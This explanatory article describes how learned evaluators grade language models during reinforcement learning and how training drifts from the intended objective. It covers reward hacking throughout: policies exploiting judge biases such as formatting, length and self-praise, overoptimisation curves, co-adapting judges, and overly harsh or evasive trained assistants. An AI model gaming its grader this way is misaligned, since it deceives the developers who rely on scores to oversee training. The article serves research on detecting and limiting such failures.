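# Learned evaluators in AI training loops and how they drift from the intended objective

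## What it means to let a model do the grading

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that grades another model's work during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader grades each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more probable. In arithmetic or programming, the grader can be a short program that compares the result with an answer key or runs some tests. No such program exists for medical advice, essays or most of what people ask of an assistant, so developers often use a model as the grader. Training then optimizes for the grade as a proxy for what the developers want. Researchers study how closely the two match as this optimization continues.

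### A training loop, step by step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. The model sampled 16 answers to each question. A second model, OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini, read each answer alongside a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and marked each criterion as met or unmet. The answer's grade was the weighted share of criteria it met. An update then made high-graded answers more likely and low-graded ones less likely, and the loop moved on to the next batch of questions.

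The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. GPT-4o-mini is the *evaluator*. The *outer objective* is what the developers want, in this case good medical answers. The *proxy reward* is the number that training maximises. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. These scores are the *gold reward*, a better measure of the outer objective that experimenters keep out of training and use to check the proxy.

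A better grader can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three frontier models as its gold measure and compared each member with human graders on medical and science answers. The members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that counts both missed and mistaken verdicts. Human graders agree with one another roughly this well on similar benchmarks, so a gold reward of this kind is about as good as another careful human grader.

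*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the word "outer", which it uses to distinguish outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the objective that training optimises and the goal the programmers had in mind. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective of a trained model that has developed its own. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, all the doors happen to be red, and the agent learns to seek red things. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. "Outer objective" here means the programmers' intended goal, so an evaluator that rewards the wrong answers is a failure of outer alignment, which can occur even when the policy has no goals.

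### How the grades become an update

Yang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what grade to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average grade of the answers to the same prompt. If the answers in a group have grades r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

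Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Take four answers with grades of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the first answer, lowers that of the last and gets no signal from the middle two. If all four had the same grade, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would provide no training signal, which *RePO* (2025) describes as a common problem on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

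Under this arithmetic, uniform leniency does no harm, because adding 0.1 to every grade in the group leaves the advantages unchanged. Small uneven errors can have a large effect, because the formula divides by the spread. Grades of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce exactly the same advantages as the widely spread grades above. Once a policy's answers to a prompt are nearly equal in quality, a slight bias in the judge's scores towards one turn of phrase can determine which answer training reinforces.

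GRPO limits each update in two ways. It clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, so a large change in a single step brings little gain. It also subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than it was under the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. Drawing 1,000 answers from a model and keeping only the highest-graded one moves the output distribution by about 6 nats, according to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

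The penalty sometimes only slows the policy's movement away from the starting model, without limiting how far the rewards can eventually move it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first well-known reasoning models, describes training with a penalty weight of only 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

### Why developers delegate

The most obvious reason to let a model grade is that training can produce too many answers for people to grade. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of more than 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 44 years of full-time work to grade them. DeepSeek avoided this problem because a program could check the answers to its mathematics, coding and logic questions.

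*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. The team did use reward models for general requests, which it had no rules to grade. But it added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps may lead to reward hacking, meaning gains in proxy reward that do not serve the outer objective.

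Human grading is expensive, even for research. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before quality suffers, but human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to provide the labels instead. People also grade some kinds of work poorly. A rater without medical training is unlikely to know whether a fluent paragraph on drug interactions is correct, and a long technical answer can take longer to check than anyone will pay for.

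Grading still takes time and money after a model replaces the person. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), calls to the judge take up most of the running time, because every answer to every prompt needs one at every step. The design therefore allows for a strong model to write the rubrics once and a cheaper one to do the repeated grading. Yang and colleagues' gold judge costs 20 times as much per token as their training judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite price as one reason weak judges remain common. Developers therefore often train with an evaluator they know is worse than the best one available.

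### Four arrangements

The oldest of the common set-ups is a *fixed reward model*. Developers collect pairs of answers with a verdict on which is better, train a model to give each answer a single score that agrees with those verdicts, and then freeze the model. The verdicts don't have to come from humans. For its helpfulness reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* used an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores differed clearly.

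A *fixed AI judge* is an existing language model that developers prompt with instructions or a rubric, without training it further, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. Anyone can read the criteria, which is an advantage over a bare number. But the judge applies the same criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them continues to be rewarded.

Some developers instead *update the judge along with the policy*. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of this in which researchers generated new training data for the reward model from the policy's latest answers, mixed in 10% of older data, and continued training both models. They did this because an old reward model may no longer be adequate for a policy that has changed. Later experiments support their reasoning. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), researchers froze the critic, a model that writes feedback on an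 agent's attempts, and final performance dropped even though everything else was unchanged. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that continuing to train an evaluator on the current policy's answers brought stronger gains than using the original policy's answers, which could make the evaluator worse. The drawback of updating the judge is that the grading standard changes during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other with no outside reference can settle on shared shortcuts.

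The last option is to let the policy judge itself. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops separate scalar reward models, which need extensive human annotation, and has the policy grade answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's grading and answering jointly. DeepSeek reports robust scoring from a small set of human annotations and attributes this to the model using its improved problem-solving ability when it grades.

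*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) considers a single network that uses the same weights to write rubrics and to solve the tasks they grade. It argues that if the task reward trained the rubric writing, the two roles could adapt to each other and inflate scores without better work. The paper instead rewards the rubric writer for ranking several attempts in the same order as verified outcomes do, so that the standard for good work depends partly on something outside the network.

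### What a grade contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of an AI judge as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's error consists of bias, which depends on features of the answer such as its length or a flattering tone, and noise, which does not. Suppose one answer deserves 0.6 and gets 0.6, while another deserves 0.5 but gets 0.7 because it opens with a neat bulleted summary. GRPO then reinforces the worse answer. Yang and colleagues point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a policy that learns to open with such a summary can raise its score on nearly every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

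Noise is a smaller worry. No habit of the policy can earn more of an error that has nothing to do with the answer, and over many thousands of grades such errors largely cancel. Selection can still be misled by them. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy equals gold reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Among answers with a high proxy score, the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

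variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of error)

When the proxy's errors have the same variance as the gold reward, only half of the apparent improvement is real, but gold reward still rises whenever proxy reward does. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold reward fall while proxy reward rose, so either the errors were distributed differently or they had some structure that the policy could exploit.

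A constant bias cannot explain such a fall either, because it cancels within each GRPO group. On a chart, as Yang and colleagues note of their own results, it only shifts a judge's whole curve up or down. The damage comes from bias that varies between answers to the same prompt and that the policy can learn to produce. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a state in which the average bias term grows while average true quality stays flat or declines.

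Nobody can measure these terms for an ordinary judge, because true quality is unobservable. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. In two of their eight settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. They suspect the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to find and amplify it. A bias in the judge therefore makes hacking possible, but the policy still has to produce the favored feature during training.

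### Three processes called drift

The most studied kind of drift happens with a fixed evaluator. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the evaluator overrates, often ones unlike any the evaluator was tested on. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the proxy score climbed to 72%, while the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. This is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward.

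The evaluator can also change during the run, so that the same answer would earn a different grade later. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a general property of adaptive systems, distinct from a judge becoming useless. The change can be harmless or even helpful. In EvoLM, one of the systems the survey covers, rubrics went from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to a check that the answer is 144. When scores rise in such a system, it may be because the answers improved or because the standard changed. The survey proposes tracking how consistently a rubric applies from one training iteration to the next.

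Finally, an evaluator's preferences can outlast the training run it graded, through the data developers use to train later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. Goblins also appeared in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did.

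## Reward models trained on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices and then keep it fixed. The raters have no further role unless the developers ask them for more data.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two answers is not a number, so developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

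P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score. The gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. For each pair, training minimises −log P(chosen answer preferred), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The adjustment is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as its prediction becomes confident and correct.

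The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a score means nothing on its own. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each of their reward models' scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero. The gap also reflects how consistently raters agree, which can differ from how much better one answer is. If every rater prefers the copy of an essay without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap between the copies will be large although the improvement is tiny. Using a single scale also rules out circular preferences. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if they don't.

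### Why the highest scores disappoint

Any reward model makes errors, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder usually overestimates the item's value and overpays.

In the earlier case, quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about one answer in 60 scores above +3, and an answer that scores exactly +3 has an expected quality of only +1.5. Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each contributes half of the 3.

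### Heavy-tailed errors

The halving rule depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns. If quality stays normally distributed but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, expected quality is about 1.0 at a score of +3 and only about 0.2 at +20. An error of +20 or more occurs about once in 7,000 answers, while a quality of even +10 or more practically never occurs. Nearly all answers with enormous scores are therefore of ordinary quality and have been scored far too high.

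Developers often use a *KL budget*, a cap on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, to keep the policy's answers similar to those used to train the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this may not help. If the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any budget, however small, some policy within the budget reaches the target on average.

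Suppose the starting policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy does so once in 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least about 1 point, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.013 nats. If the probability of scoring above t falls as 1/t³, the policy could get the same gain from answers scoring above 1,000,000 with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence needed would stay at about 1 nat however high those scores were. With a heavy tail, average reward can therefore grow without limit while almost all answers stay the same and average quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

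KL divergence barely increases under such changes because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of a millionfold increase is only about 14. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cap on Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm, so rare but huge increases raise it much more. The change above that produced a KL divergence of 0.013 nats produces an order-2 Rényi divergence of 6.9 nats.

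Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails, and found little sign that they do. They used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best ones were so improbable that producing one in 1% of answers would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and later reward models may differ.

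Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Real policies nevertheless get worse under heavy optimisation, and the researchers suspect this is because error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they occur only among middling answers. Those answers then receive almost all of the very highest scores.

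### Goodhart's law

These are all cases of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

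*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure also selects for noise in it. The normal and heavy-tailed examples with independent errors are both regressional, although Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model uses normal noise and so predicts only disappointing results. They consider this type unavoidable with any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

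*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that is trained on data in which longer answers are always better, and so keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

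### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

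They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which amounts to a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed a simple curve in each case:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

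Here α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The team chose these forms because they fitted the data and did not derive them from theory. But the team chose the best-of-n form using results only up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve is easy to work through with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Distance d | KL (nats) | Samples n (approx.) | Gain in gold reward |
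|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Six samples give three quarters of the largest possible gain, and 22,000 samples do no better. At d = 4 the gain is zero, even though the proxy score has risen throughout.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

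KL distances are hard to compare between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same change in gold reward, because each step modifies a policy that earlier steps have already modified. A KL budget that suits one method may be badly wrong for the other. When gold reward was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

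Gao and colleagues link their coefficients, α and β, to types of Goodhart's law. They interpret α being lower than the slope of the proxy score as regressional Goodhart, since independent noise accounts for a fixed share of the gain in that score. They attribute β, and so the eventual decline, mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

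### What changes the curve

Larger reward models did better. As they grew, β shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a given size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that in creative writing, larger reward models continued to help even when they were bigger than the policy they trained.

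More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, Gao and colleagues' reward models predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

The larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster than the smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

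A KL penalty was a weak defence. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula suggests that fresh comparisons would help more. If developers split the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model at each one, the reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same. The team did not test this prediction.

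The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it measures only how far the proxy departs from them. It leaves out errors by human raters, who can choose answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

The curve's shape has some theoretical support. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't guarantee an eventual decline. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with proxy score among the starting model's answers.

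### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of adding comparisons. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Increasing either the budget or the number of comparisons adds little when the other is small.

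In the proof, there is a large collection of possible answers whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of them are relevant to any given prompt. A policy that diverges from its starting distribution by K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers. The best of m random answers is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so setting m = e^K limits the gain in quality to at most σ√(2K).

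The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. Its gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The paper also shows that a policy can get close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers gives their full ranking. Using √(2M) answers instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm when M is large, so the achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. A similar argument works when raters make random mistakes of the kind the Bradley-Terry model allows.

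Under this law, the achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises √log M from about 3.0 to 4.3, which increases the gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

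However, plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact square root. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. When the researchers added rating noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. They didn't train any policies in these tests, and they used a model's preferences instead of people's.

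The law also helps determine how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows as log(pM), since a smaller one leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget rises by only about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, the number of samples should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers cannot calculate a stopping point from the law alone. They would have to find the peak at one dataset size, using a trusted measure of quality, and scale the budget from there.

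The theory more directly predicts that gold reward will plateau than that it will fall. Its ideal reward model gives an average score to any answer that the comparisons give no information about, so further optimisation against it neither helps nor hurts. But a trained network extrapolates, and can give high scores to unfamiliar bad answers. That would explain why gold reward falls in experiments once optimisation has used up the information in the comparisons.

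### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of the training methods that skip the separate reward model. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each answer, equal to λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant for the prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on raters' choices.

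In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset. Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, models often peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest models began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well.

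These methods train on a fixed set of answers, so the usual explanation, that a policy produces unfamiliar answers and a reward model misjudges them, doesn't directly apply. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to how little the training objective constrains the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimises the DPO loss. So does one that gives each of them 1% and the third 98%, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two rated answers. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences that were not in the data.

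A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which developers often use to assess it, is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the implied reward and the win rate among models of the same size. Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with others that answer immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the others produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two groups also differed in training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

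## Replacing human labels with AI judgements

The Bradley-Terry formula works with comparisons from any source, and a language model can compare two answers far more cheaply than a person can. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF procedure but has a model choose the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer over another with the probability that an AI does. The reward model then learns the AI's preferences, including any that people don't share.

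### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels of which answers were harmful. They relied instead on a "constitution" they wrote, made up of 16 short principles for rewriting answers and 16 for comparing them.

The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, but which also helped with harmful requests. In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they asked for a revision without the harmful content, the model advised against hacking. It went through four rounds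 of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

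The second stage replaced the human rater with a *feedback model*. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The feedback model then received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the better answer was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two letters as the label for the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 70% to 30% sets a target gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two answers' scores. These graded labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner.

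The researchers also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It then almost always gave one answer a probability near 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. This limit caps the target difference between the two answers' reward scores at about 0.41, so the reward model learns which answer was preferred but almost nothing about how strongly.

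The researchers combined the 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never gave evasive answers.

That comparison partly reflects a change in instructions. When the human harmlessness labels were collected, Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. For the final tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection. The model trained on human labels had therefore learned an older standard than the one used to test it. Written principles are easier to update, because developers can change them without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

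### Where people still enter

Constitutional AI removes human labels only for harmlessness. People provided all the helpfulness comparisons, and the model that wrote the first answers had also learned from human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest. The researchers wrote the principles, which they describe as fairly ad hoc. They also wrote the sample critiques, revisions and comparisons that showed the models what to do.

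People also had to notice when training went wrong. Some policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. In response, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers.

### Human and AI labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels with everything else held equal, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2 L, a large language model, gave to the same pairs of answers. They then used each reward model to train a policy that started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. PaLM 2 L judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

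Human raters compared the trained policies with each other and with the starting model. The table also includes two variants in which PaLM 2 XS did the judging.

| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with same-size labeller preferred to starting model | 68% | not tested |
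| Direct AI feedback preferred to starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table are not statistically significant. In a third task, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers to sensitive prompts harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

Because people made these final judgements, a policy could not win merely by scoring well with its AI labeller. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have influenced raters, but they still beat it after a correction for length. On another dataset, neither method brought a meaningful improvement after a similar correction.

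Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On summaries, PaLM 2 L's labels matched those of human raters 78% of the time, and in an earlier study, people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. But the team tested the AI only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are probably easier.

More surprisingly, the policy trained on labels from the same-size labeller, PaLM 2 XS, did almost as well as the one trained on PaLM 2 L's, even though PaLM 2 XS agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of pairs. This would make sense if many of the small model's mistakes were noise that cancelled out over many comparisons, but the team did not test that explanation. Accuracy can still matter, since in a separate test of two policies, the one trained on more accurate AI labels did significantly better.

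### Using the judge's score directly

A reward model trained on AI labels is a compressed copy of the judge, and it becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. Lee and colleagues also tried *direct AI feedback*, which has no reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, the researchers average all ten, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

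score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a probability of 60% to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.4. This average can separate two answers that would both have received a 7 as single ratings. The researchers then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

Raters preferred summaries from direct feedback to those from same-size RLAIF 60% of the time. Both policies used PaLM 2 XS as the judge, so the difference came from removing the reward model. But direct feedback requires the judge to score every answer throughout training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF it labels a set of pairs once.

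### How much a stronger teacher explains

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned how much of the benefit of training on AI feedback came from the feedback itself. Open-source developers at the time usually fine-tuned a model on answers from a *teacher* such as GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preferences from a stronger *critic* such as GPT-4. Any improvement from the second step could have come from the feedback or simply from the critic being a stronger model than the teacher.

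To separate the effect of AI feedback from the effect of imitating a stronger model, the researchers trained several open models on the same set of prompts. One version of each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%, using DPO. Another imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. Feedback often raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the preferences, the feedback step added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

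In each case the critic also judged the final test, using the same prompt that had produced the training labels. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes the success of imitation more striking.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparing pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but few pairs contain an answer as good as the teacher's typical one, so imitating the teacher works better even though its answers are not the best available.

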